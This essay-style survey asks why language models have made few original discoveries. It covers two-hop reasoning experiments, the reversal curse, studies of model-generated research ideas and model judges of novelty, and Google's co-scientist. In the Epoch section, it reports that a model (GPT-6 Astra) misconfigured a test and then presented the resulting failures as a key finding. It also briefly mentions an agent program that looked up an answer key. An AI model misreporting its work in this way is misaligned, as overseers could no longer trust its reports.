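| Language models can't do original research (Wyeth) | Production | A different kind of system; language models would prove no open conjecture that people cared about |
| Weights are fixed and models have no idle thought (Gwern) | Production | Continual learning, and time spent searching without a request |
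| Nobody has asked properly (Tabarrok in 2023, Kokotajlo's first question) | Production, because the search never starts | A request and a good scaffold; existing models might be enough |
| There are too many combinations (Alexander) | Selection | Better heuristics, either built into a scaffold or learned in training |
| Experiments are scarce (a reader in the LessWrong thread) | Testing | Cheaper or faster experiments, with mathematics ahead because it needs none |
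| People can't agree on what counts (RAND) | Recognition | A result too important and too clearly the model's own to dispute |

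## From 2023: why facts learned separately are not joined unprompted

Most answers to Patel's question were guesses about a broad, loosely defined ability. Meanwhile, several research groups were testing whether a model that knows two facts can combine them, which is a much narrower ability. Models often couldn't, at least when they had to answer immediately.

### Two lookups in one pass

Completing the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" requires two facts, that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that Yoko Ono was his wife. If a model writes down Lennon's name first, it only has to recall one fact at a time. If it must answer immediately, it has to find Lennon internally and then use that result to find Ono. The literature calls this latent two-hop reasoning.

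The difficulty comes from the transformer design that nearly all language models use. A transformer passes text upwards through a fixed stack of layers (32 in the smaller version of Meta's Llama 3, 80 in a larger one). At each token the model keeps a long list of numbers, which every layer reads and adds to. One part of a layer copies information from earlier tokens, and another supplies facts stored in that layer's weights. Information doesn't move back down the stack, so if the model works out a name in layer 20, it can't use that name to look up a fact stored only in layer 10.

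Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced this process in six models, using questions built from the database Wikidata. A model might get the answer right merely because "Imagine" and Yoko Ono often appear together, so they dropped any question that the model could also answer from "The spouse of Imagine is". To find out what a list of numbers stood for, they copied it into a second prompt, which got the model to describe it in words. The typical sequence was as follows:

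1. In the early layers, at the word "Imagine", the model looks up the performer and finds Lennon.
2. In the middle layers, it copies this information to the last word of the prompt, "is".
3. In the later layers, it looks up Lennon's spouse and finds Ono.

In the 32-layer Llama 3, the intermediate name first appeared at about layer 9 on average when the model answered correctly, and at about layer 12 when it didn't. This suggests the model sometimes retrieves Lennon only after the layers that could have led it to Ono. To test this, the researchers took the numbers from a later layer and fed them back in at an earlier one, so the model could use the layers in between again. Depending on the model and the word, this corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers. These figures are somewhat generous, because an answer counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and 32 layers make 496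 pairs.

The usual measure of this problem is the compositionality gap, which *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) credits to Ofir Press and colleagues. It is the share of questions that a model gets wrong even though it can answer each of the single-fact questions involved. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report counts for the 32-layer Llama 3 that imply a gap of 41% for questions that combine two facts and 59% for those that combine three or four.

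Liu and colleagues also found that the order of intermediate facts first, then the answer, breaks down in longer chains. On four-fact questions, the final answer could become readable at about layer 4, before the first intermediate fact at about layer 6. In their account, the early layers recall many related things at once and the later layers pick out the answer. Such a model can sometimes reach a familiar answer by association, without following the chain, but this presumably helps much less with a link that nobody has written about.

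### Facts that models can recall from only one end

Sometimes a model can't recall even a single fact, because the question reverses the order in which the model learned it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, each paraphrased 30 times. They gave the model descriptions and asked for names. The largest GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time when the training sentences had put the description first ("The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne"), but never when they had put the name first. In that case, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

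The researchers saw a similar pattern when they asked models about real people. GPT-4 could name the parents of celebrities 79% of the time. But when asked for the child of a parent it had named correctly, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even with ten tries per question. For example, it could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. GPT-4's later training may have made it less likely to discuss private individuals, but models without such training showed the same imbalance.

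The problem is recall rather than logic, since GPT-4 easily reversed statements in its prompt. Next-word prediction is a likely cause. A sentence that puts Hawthorne's name before the title trains the model to predict the title from the name, but not the name from the title. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. GLM, a model trained to fill gaps using the text on both sides, answered about 80% of reversed questions in a test where Llama answered none. Changing Llama's training objective raised its score by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) got large improvements by training models on text in both directions. They argue that more ordinary text won't solve the problem, because so many facts are rare.

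Swanson's search, which led from thick blood to fish oil, depended on this kind of recall. A model trained on an article about fish oil learns what fish oil does, but it won't necessarily recall fish oil when the subject is blood. Swanson had an index, which he could search equally well by either term.

### Facts that never appeared in combination

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained a small transformer from scratch on a made-up world of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. The training text contained every fact. For 95% of the facts, it also contained many of the two-step combinations that follow from them, and the researchers held out the other combinations for testing.

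After about 14,000 steps, the model had learned its training text almost perfectly but had never got more than 9.2% of the unseen combinations right. The researchers continued training for roughly 50 times as long, and its accuracy on those combinations approached 100%. Such late success, long after a model has memorised its training data, is called grokking. The model first memorised each combination separately, then developed a general procedure that needs less storage, with the first lookup in the lower layers and the second in the upper ones.

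The model never learned to combine the other 5% of facts, which had appeared only on their own, even after two million training steps. The upper layers store a second copy of a fact only if it has served as the second step in some training example, so these facts were stored only in the lower layers, where the model could no longer reach them. Letting different layers share weights helped. The model also had no trouble comparing facts such as two people's ages, because it could look up both at once in the same layers.

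This could explain why ordinary language models had earlier shown clear signs of the first lookup but much weaker signs of the second. Larger models were better than smaller ones only at the first lookup.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tried the experiment on GPT-4o and three smaller commercial or open models. In one of their invented examples, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned 693 such pairs of facts, with the two facts in each pair in separate documents. For 450 of the pairs, the training also included a question such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" with its answer, so that the models could learn to combine the facts. On the other 243 pairs, the models could usually find the birthplace if they wrote out their reasoning, but they did no better than chance when they answered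 directly.

The order of the layers can't fully explain the failure. Balesni and colleagues made Llama 3 store the marriages in its lower layers and the birthplaces in its higher ones, but this didn't help. Facts stored in random layers would also be in the right order about half the time, so the model should have succeeded sometimes. They suspect that the form of the intermediate result also matters. A model that has learned to produce "Hay" as an answer may represent the name in a way that doesn't work for looking up facts about Hay. Writing the name down and reading it back avoids this problem.

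Models had some success when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt, or when only one fact was invented. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 that a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. Across many such questions, it answered about 20% correctly without writing out its reasoning. It could recall over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have scored about 64% if it had always combined the facts it could recall.

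Facts added late in training might behave differently from facts learned in pretraining. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, addressed this by pretraining small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models correctly answered up to 97% of single-fact questions but only about 1% of questions that combined two facts. The researchers then added combined facts about some of the people to the pretraining text, in nine different formats. With the best format, accuracy on new two-step questions about those people rose to 76%. For everyone else, it stayed at 1% or 2% in every format. Text that spelled out the intermediate person had no effect on its own. This is discouraging because scientific articles usually spell out their intermediate steps.

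Karmim and colleagues conclude that models can combine facts about a person only if they have already seen that person in such combinations. This seems too strong, because Nadia had never appeared in one. But Scala probably had, because pretraining text must often lead to its creator indirectly. Both results fit Wang and colleagues' account, in which a model can combine two facts only if the second has served as a second step before. If so, a model can combine a new fact with a well-used one but will struggle to combine two obscure facts. Connecting two literatures that don't cite each other is close to the worst case. However, the largest model in the 2026 experiment had fewer than a billion weights, and much larger models may do better.

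### Facts that training does combine

The experiment with the unnamed city, which Demski had offered as a reason to expect discoveries, seems to contradict this. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) replaced the names of five cities with labels such as "City 50337" and gave GPT-3.5 only their distances and directions from known places at least 2,000 kilometres away. The model then named the cities correctly 56% of the time on average, without written reasoning. It could often also pick out a typical local food, which requires a further step after identifying the city.

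In another task, the model saw individual coin flips and had to learn how biased each coin was. Distinguishing a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with reasonable confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the model must have pooled information from many documents. It did worse when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt and didn't let it reason in writing. Its performance was unreliable, especially on more complicated patterns. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks both attempted.

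The most likely reason this worked, when linking Russ to Showing didn't, is that the hidden fact helped predict the training data. Once the weights in effect identify City 50337 as Paris, about 5,000 training examples become easier to predict. Linking Russ to Showing makes neither "Russ is married to Hay" nor "Hay was born in Showing" easier to predict. Most undiscovered connections don't help with prediction either, because nobody has yet written anything that depends on them.

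### What newer models can do without writing

For a test published in January 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote questions about real facts that are unlikely to appear together, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) gives these scores for models that had to answer immediately:

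| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. No model did much better than chance on questions that combined four facts. The Gemini scores are a little less certain than the others, because nobody outside Google can switch off that model's written reasoning. Greenblatt supplied the start of the answer and marked any response that included reasoning as wrong. He estimated a bit under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated the scores.

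The scores for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro also depend on the numbers from 1 to 300, which Greenblatt added after each question. This raised Gemini's score on two-fact questions from 46% to 60%. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but they give the model more positions at which to compute. They don't give it more layers, so a shortage of layers can't be the only thing limiting these models.

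Models combine facts much more easily when they can look them up side by side. In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would continue to struggle to combine facts without writing anything out, and proposed a test question: what is the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Euler died? Three years later, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. On a larger set of such sums, Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right. When the question asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, which adds a lookup that depends on the results of the others, its score dropped to 7.3% and Gemini's to 36%. One would expect this pattern from Wang and colleagues' small transformer.

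The weakness in two-step recall therefore shrank considerably between GPT-4 and the leading models of late 2025, and Greenblatt expected further improvement. Newer models aren't always better, since Opus 4 beat Opus 4.5 on the main test. Models also seem to do better with more familiar facts, though the evidence is mixed. With better-known facts, Opus 4 improved from 31% to 52%, while Gemini fell from 60% to 53%, possibly because of quirks in how it responded to the test.

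### How much this explains

All these questions specify which facts to combine, but a model processing an article on Raynaud's has no such prompt. It would have to recall what thins the blood, which reverses the order in which the fish-oil articles state the fact, and then connect this to Raynaud's, while predicting the next word of a text about something else. The experiments therefore give a good reason why models don't make such connections in passing, as Patel thought a well-read person would.

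They are much less help in explaining why people who deliberately looked for discoveries didn't make them. By 2022, researchers knew that models often answer better when prompted to reason step by step. So when Patel asked his question in 2023, anyone could already get around the problem by having a model write down what it knew about each subject. With written reasoning, Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of Greenblatt's questions, including those that combined four facts. Early models used written steps less well, which may account for some of the delay, but an inability to join two given facts can't have been the main obstacle for long.

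Even when the facts are in the prompt, a model may still have to search for them. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models tend to guess when the prompt also contains distracting statements. This happens partly because models answer too fast, and newer models handle simple cases well. Opus 4.5 could follow three lookups through tables in its prompt without an error when the prompt repeated the material.

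Wang and colleagues set a harder task, in which written reasoning didn't help either. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro about 28,000 simple facts and asked it to compare two entities related only through two others. Guessing would have scored 33%. Gemini scored 28.7% when it answered immediately and 11.3% when it reasoned in writing, mostly because it responded that the question had no answer. A small transformer trained on the facts until it grokked them scored 99.3%. Newer Gemini models would probably do better, but the task resembles research in one important way, since the question doesn't indicate which of the 28,000 facts matter.

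Written reasoning doesn't fix the reversal curse either. A model may write "thick blood" and still fail to think of fish oil. It could instead list every dietary supplement it knows and recall what each does, or look up blood thinning in a database. But someone or something has to start that search, and Swanson's field had already found that there are far too many pairs to examine them all. A model that lists forty blood-thinning substances has joined forty pairs of facts correctly, but it still has to work out which, if any, is worth testing on patients.

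## From 2024: producing ideas and telling the good ones apart

To discover fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's, a researcher has to think of it and then pick it out from the other candidates. Since 2024, researchers have tested how well models do each step. They have mostly used research proposals, because an expert can score a proposal in minutes, while a discovery may take years to confirm.

### Ideas that looked better before anyone tried them

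Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford ran the best-known test. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), they recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Some wrote ideas for new projects, and others scored ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The model ran within software that looked up relevant papers, had it generate 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the experts' ideas. When one of the three Stanford researchers chose among the model's ideas by hand, the average rose to 5.81. Reviewers thought the model's ideas were slightly less feasible, however.

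These scores show only how the ideas struck a reader. For the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas that the organisers had assigned at random, and reviewers scored the finished projects. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how far the average scores moved:

| Quality scored | Model's ideas | Experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
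| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone tried the ideas, the model's scored higher on effectiveness, by 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards they scored lower, by 4.13 to 4.78. That final gap is too small to be statistically reliable, but the larger fall in the model's scores is reliable. Reviewers can only guess whether a proposal will work until the project is finished and they can look at the results.

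How the scaffold chose its ideas probably explains part of the fall. It picked the ones that looked best to a model out of thousands, whereas the experts didn't have thousands to pick from. Picking the best-looking candidates tends to select some that look better than they are, and the more candidates there are, the larger the overestimate. So the model may have produced better ideas than the ones people tested but ranked them too low to be chosen. Nobody carried out the rejected ideas, so we can't tell.

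### How widely the ideas range

Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas were distinct. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, studied this repetition on a much larger scale. They started with 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. For each preprint, they extracted the question and its background, left out the authors' own hypotheses, and had 26 models propose hypotheses. They then sent five of these to the preprint's authors. In response, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings on novelty, feasibility, the chance of being true and willingness to adopt the idea.

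Models that answer without written reasoning proposed hypotheses much like one another's. Training on human approval, which tends to narrow what models write, may be part of the reason. Models that reason first proposed a wider range of hypotheses, and size alone didn't explain the difference. Bao and colleagues couldn't determine whether these models' hypotheses are more or less varied than people's.

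Scientists seldom propose a null hypothesis, such as that a drug has no effect or that two things are unrelated, and every model did so even less often, including those that could search the web. Bao and colleagues blame the training text, because scientists rarely publish their failures. They add that a good null hypothesis requires knowing what other people expect. For example, "fish oil does not cure baldness" may well be true, but it isn't interesting, because nobody thought it did.

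The scientists' ratings are also biased. The scientists preferred hypotheses that resembled the ones in their own papers. They rated such hypotheses as less novel but more likely to be true, and they cared more about truth. A model would therefore have received lower ratings for proposing something far from a scientist's own thinking, whether or not it was right. The ideas were also untested, so their scores could fall once somebody carried them out, as the scores in Si's study did.

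### Agents that choose their own questions

In both studies, people supplied the topic or the question. Later experiments left more of the choice to agents. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that wrote five papers, choosing each question within an area that a person had set in a sentence or two. In development runs, changing those sentences changed the kind of research the agent produced. AI reviewers judged the papers roughly good enough for a workshop but not for a main conference, and rated their novelty and generality low. The study concludes that such agents most need to improve at finding questions that matter.

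*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports on teams of agents that worked in several unrelated fields without ideas from people. The agents produced small extensions of known results, the kind of work that the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn called normal science. Some of their results were already in the literature, and it was still unclear how many of the rest would survive review.

The largest experiment of this kind, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv, ended in November 2026. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes it in detail. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models. People provided the topics, hardware and budgets, but weren't supposed to write code or edit papers.

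Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than humans' but introduced far fewer new concepts. The size of the novelty gap depends on the comparison. Two Gemini models read 202 of the studies alongside human preprints from the same months, without seeing who had written them. Scoring out of 10, they rated the agents 2.01 points higher on rigour and only 0.39 points lower on novelty. Ahmad's team also compared 125 of the agents' studies on continual learning with 166 human papers on the subject accepted by major conferences. Of the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. A fix that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies. Most of the agents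 had only diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves.

The comparison with conference papers is unfair to the agents because conferences had already rejected the weaker human papers. If conferences accept one submission in four and none of the rejected ones introduces anything new, then only about 23% of all human submissions do, which is close to the agents' 20%. Plenty of rejected papers do contain new methods, so there is probably a real gap, but a smaller one than 90% to 20%. Maier also relays a finding that doesn't depend on these percentages. Where agents and people had asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

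More agents didn't necessarily mean more variety. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring. They readily reported failure once negative results earned as much credit as positive ones, and only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. So the shortage of null hypotheses in Bao's study may partly reflect what people usually reward.

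### Models as judges of new ideas

A scaffold that generates thousands of ideas usually relies on a model to choose among them. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested how well six models judge novelty, for the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit. The human ideas came from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. According to Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, 154 were from highly rated papers whose reviewers had praised their originality, and 145 were from poorly rated papers whose reviewers had disputed it. Another 154 ideas came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was given only a research area and told to propose something novel. The team assumed that Claude's ideas were less novel than the 154 from highly rated papers. As a check, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs of human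 and Claude ideas, most of which the best-performing model had misjudged, and preferred the human idea every time.

The judges' verdicts depended heavily on how the team worded the request. One prompt said that reviewers at a top conference had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not. Another asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers. With the second prompt, GPT-5.4's accuracy on pairs of human and model ideas was 52.6 percentage points lower, falling below 50% (ties counted as errors). The two prompts led to different verdicts on 55.8% of the pairs. At least one verdict on each of those pairs must be wrong, whether or not the team's labels are correct.

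When humans had written all the ideas, the same change of wording lowered GPT-5.4's score by only about 7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by about 21. A developer who had tested both judges on human papers would have chosen GPT-5.4 as the steadier one, even though its score collapsed on ideas written by a model.

Giving the judges more time to reason made little difference. Showing them related papers helped only some of them, and occasionally misled them. One judge correctly called an idea novel, then dismissed it as a "direct combination of existing ingredients" after seeing papers that presented its two components separately. This is a serious fault in a judge of connections, because every connection combines existing ingredients, and the same judge might well have rejected fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's.

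Newer models were available by the time the results came out. Sternlicht and colleagues also tested one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a high reasoning budget and unlimited web searches. It scored 0.78 out of a possible 1, which was 0.11 below Opus 4.6, and cost ten times as much. Two specialised systems for judging novelty, one of which the same researchers helped build, did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt.

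Other studies suggest that models are too generous. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) found that model judges consistently rated model-written research questions as highly novel, while human experts disagreed. The judges also tended to miss that many of the questions were narrow. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), models avoided the verdict "not novel" and looked for some novelty even where there was none. Outside machine learning, Bao and colleagues had three models rate hypotheses on the same scale as the scientists. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings, and most of the models' ratings clustered just above the middle of the scale.

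Judges do much better when they can run something. The agents in Ahmad's experiment set up their own journal, which produced 1,408 reviews for $52.65. Referees who read only the text raised the right objection to 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. A draft without that objection was therefore hardly more likely to be sound than one with it. When the referees were unavailable, the agent acting as editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes, including a program that had looked up the answer key.

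### Judging their own work

Researchers spend much of their time judging their own unfinished work. Epoch AI tested models on this while trying to automate its own jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, published in October. Six models each got 11 tasks, including research design and short research reports, with roughly the context a new employee would have. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

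Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Ahmad's agents made a similar mistake when they plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which occur when a program sends requests too quickly, as a "collapse" in self-improvement.

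In the November round, Hong found that newer models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Relying on a first attempt should be fairly easy to fix, because a scaffold can require twenty. But a model that prefers its own work to something better may not choose well among them. Epoch's staff wrote the requirements and graded the results, and there were few tasks, so the test is better evidence of how models fail than of how often they do.

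### Why a fairly good judge is not enough

Even a judge much better than these would have trouble when good ideas are rare. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is good, and a judge passes 80% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 100,000 ideas, the judge passes 80 of the 100 good ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 bad ones. Only 80 of the 5,075 ideas that pass are good, or about 1.6%.

In general, if $b$ is the share of ideas that are good, and the judge passes a share $s$ of the good ideas and a share $f$ of the bad, then the share of passed ideas that are good is

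$$\frac{bs}{bs + (1-b)f}.$$

When $b$ is small, almost everything depends on $f$. The table shows what different improvements would do for the same 100,000 ideas.

| Judge | Good ideas passed | Bad ideas passed | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 80% of good and 5% of bad | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| Passes every good idea and 5% of bad | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |
| Passes 80% of good and 0.5% of bad | 80 | about 500 | 14% |
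| Two independent judges like the first, who must agree | 64 | about 250 | 20% |
| Passes 80% of good and 0.05% of bad | 80 | about 50 | 62% |
| A perfect verifier | 100 | 0 | 100% |

Rejecting bad ideas helps much more than learning to recognise more of the good ones, which barely helps. The studies of novelty suggest that models are reluctant to reject bad ideas. A second judge helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first, but two copies of one model mostly make the same mistakes. Maier notes that many of Ahmad's agents ran on the same few families of models and had the same blind spots.

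The first judge is still useful because it cuts the number of ideas somebody would have to test for each good one from 1,000 to about 63. Those tests would cost about $630 in total if each is a $10 computing job, but about $63 million if each is a $1 million clinical trial. A model with the same ability to produce and judge ideas could therefore look like a prolific discoverer in one field and a useless one in another.

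Producing better ideas would help as much as judging them better. If one idea in 100 were good instead of one in 1,000, 14% of the ideas accepted by the original judge would be good, the same share as if it had accepted a tenth as many bad ideas. It is therefore hard to tell from a system's successes alone whether it has become better at having ideas or at choosing them.

### Whether taste can be trained

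Some people regard research taste as a separate ability that models lack, and forecasts of automated AI research depend partly on whether they are right. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative test in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They collected pairs of competing methods from AI papers, such as two ways of bypassing a model's safety training, and trained GPT-4.1 to predict which had done better on a set of benchmarks. They trained it on 6,000 older pairs and tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea had appeared after the model's training data ended.

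Before this training, GPT-4.1 was right 51.9% of the time, even with a program that looked up relevant papers. Afterwards it was right 77% of the time. The untrained score may understate the model's ability, because the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. The trained model did about equally well whether the newer or the older idea had won, so it apparently wasn't just picking the newer idea, a shortcut that could work because authors usually report that their own new method won.

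The researchers also gave 45 of the pairs to human experts, with five voting on each. The experts' majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained system on 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, the size of the system's lead is uncertain. The experts agreed with their own majority 75.1% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected from five people tossing coins. On this task, at least, the experts showed little evidence of a taste that models might lack.

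People judge research better when they know it well. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) had 1,342 researchers rank their own conference submissions. The papers they ranked highest later received twice as many citations as those they ranked lowest, and the rankings predicted citations better than the reviewers' scores did. However, the researchers were judging finished papers, and they may have promoted their favourites more. It is harder to show that anyone can judge an idea well before the work is done.

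Suppose a judge gives every idea a score, and the scores of good and bad ideas follow bell curves of equal width. If the judge ranks a good idea above a bad one 77% of the time, and its passing score is low enough to admit 80% of the good ideas, it will also admit about 42% of the bad ones. If one idea in 1,000 is good, only 0.19% of those that pass will be good. The judge in the table's first row would have to rank a good idea above a bad one 96% of the time.

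The weaker judge can make up for this by being stricter. If it sets the bar so high that only 5% of good ideas pass, about 1.4% of what passes will be good, nearly the better judge's share. Getting the same number of good ideas then requires generating 16 times as many, which a model can do easily if it can avoid repeating itself. These figures are only a rough guide, because Wen's pairs consisted of methods that someone had thought worth testing, and telling a good idea from a hopeless one should be easier.

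Other researchers have trained judges on different records of success. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model, with 14 billion weights, on their scientists' ratings. Their biology version was right 69% of the time when predicting which of two hypotheses a scientist would call more novel, while the best ready-made model of this type performed at chance. Conference reviewers agree with each other about 61% of the time, but that figure isn't directly comparable because they judge whole papers. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training even smaller models on public benchmark results. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a judge trained on pairs of papers from the same field and year, one with many more citations than the other. This judge then supplies the reward for training a second model to propose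 ideas.

General ability does not seem to be enough for taste, since strong models without task-specific training did badly on Wen's task and on Ai2's. But training raised Wen's system well above 50%, which suggests that a model can learn taste from enough examples with known outcomes. Written reasoning didn't seem necessary. When Wen and colleagues trained the model to reason before it answered, accuracy was only 48%, though the reasoning it was trained on came from the model itself and was probably poor.

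The right training examples are hard to find. A judge trained on scientists' ratings will learn their preference for safe ideas that resemble their own. A judge trained on citations will learn what is fashionable, and in 1890 would have had no reason to rate Mendel's paper highly. Benchmark results are more objective, but they exist only where people have already agreed on what to measure, so they are little help in deciding which new questions are worth asking. Bao and colleagues argue that a model can learn a field's current taste more easily than it can learn how scientists come to revise it.

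The follow-up to Si's study recommended feeding experimental results back into the search for ideas. This would give a model examples of its own successes and failures, including ideas that no journal would have published. Such examples could build up quickly in machine learning, where an experiment may take hours. A trial like the one that tested fish oil takes weeks to produce each result, even after the patients have been found.

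## From early 2025: what changed when models were connected to experiments

Until 2025, most systems used to generate scientific ideas only read and wrote text. Some researchers think such a system can't discover much, however capable it becomes, because people learn which ideas are true by testing them in the real world. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, holds a related view about how machines should learn.

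### What published text leaves out

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for the natural sciences. Scientists publish their conclusions but seldom write down what they learned in the lab, such as which recipes need an extra adjustment, which reagents vary between suppliers and which curves look too clean to be real. They also rarely publish their failures. Several battery groups may have tried the same family of materials and dropped it without reporting the results. A model that has read only their papers might well recommend it again.

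Failed experiments contain useful information. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a machine-learning model trained on unpublished failed syntheses beat experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds. They also cite a test in which language models could extend known results but consistently missed anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. Bisht and colleagues blame this on the shortage of published failures, though other weaknesses could also explain it.

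Some results contradict the published literature. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a crystal pattern with five-fold symmetry, which the accepted theory ruled out. Bisht and colleagues think a model trained on the literature would probably have discarded it. Many of Shechtman's colleagues wanted to discard it too, so people who know the literature can make the same mistake.

These gaps are partly a record-keeping problem. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes scientists who write their working methods into short instruction files for agents, and laboratories that can give agents their old notebooks. These records won't capture what experts can't put into words, but they would cover much of the rest.

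Bisht and colleagues accept that a model can connect two fields by reading about both, much as Swanson did with an index. So the dispute is over how much a system can discover by reading before somebody has to run an experiment.

### Google's co-scientist

In February 2025, Google announced its AI co-scientist, a system of several agents built on the Gemini model. One agent proposes hypotheses, another groups similar ones, and a third criticises them. The system then compares the hypotheses in pairs, and another agent combines and improves the winners. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), most of the computation goes into checking hypotheses against papers and databases. The system doesn't run experiments, so people have to do that afterwards.

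This system had produced the five hypotheses that LessWrong readers argued about. The question came from José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London, who wanted to know how the same pieces of DNA, called cf-PICIs, had spread across different species of bacteria. Cf-PICIs sit inside bacteria and can build their own protein shell, but they need a virus's tail to get into another bacterium. After years of experiments, the team found that cf-PICIs take tails from many kinds of virus, and that the tail determines which bacteria they can enter.

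The team put the question to the co-scientist before publishing the answer. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) reports that the co-scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched the team's. The ranking partly answers the objection that one of five guesses is likely to sound right, because the first guess alone is much less likely to.

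A critic quoted in ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025) questioned how new the idea was, pointing out that the system had received a 2023 paper in which Penadés's team already described a version of the hypothesis. The paper reported that cf-PICIs take tails from viruses, but the team then believed they could take them only from viruses infecting the same cell. The team later learned that cf-PICIs also pick up loose tails outside the cell. The system may have succeeded partly because it did not take into account the limit that had held the researchers back. Penadés said that everything had already been published, but in separate pieces.

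The hypothesis therefore made a fairly short connection. It is still a counterexample to the strongest claim about reading, since the system arrived at a true statement that nobody had published. It is weaker evidence that the system could do research unaided. Penadés explained, in Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, that the team had chosen a question it had already explored and knew to have an interesting answer.

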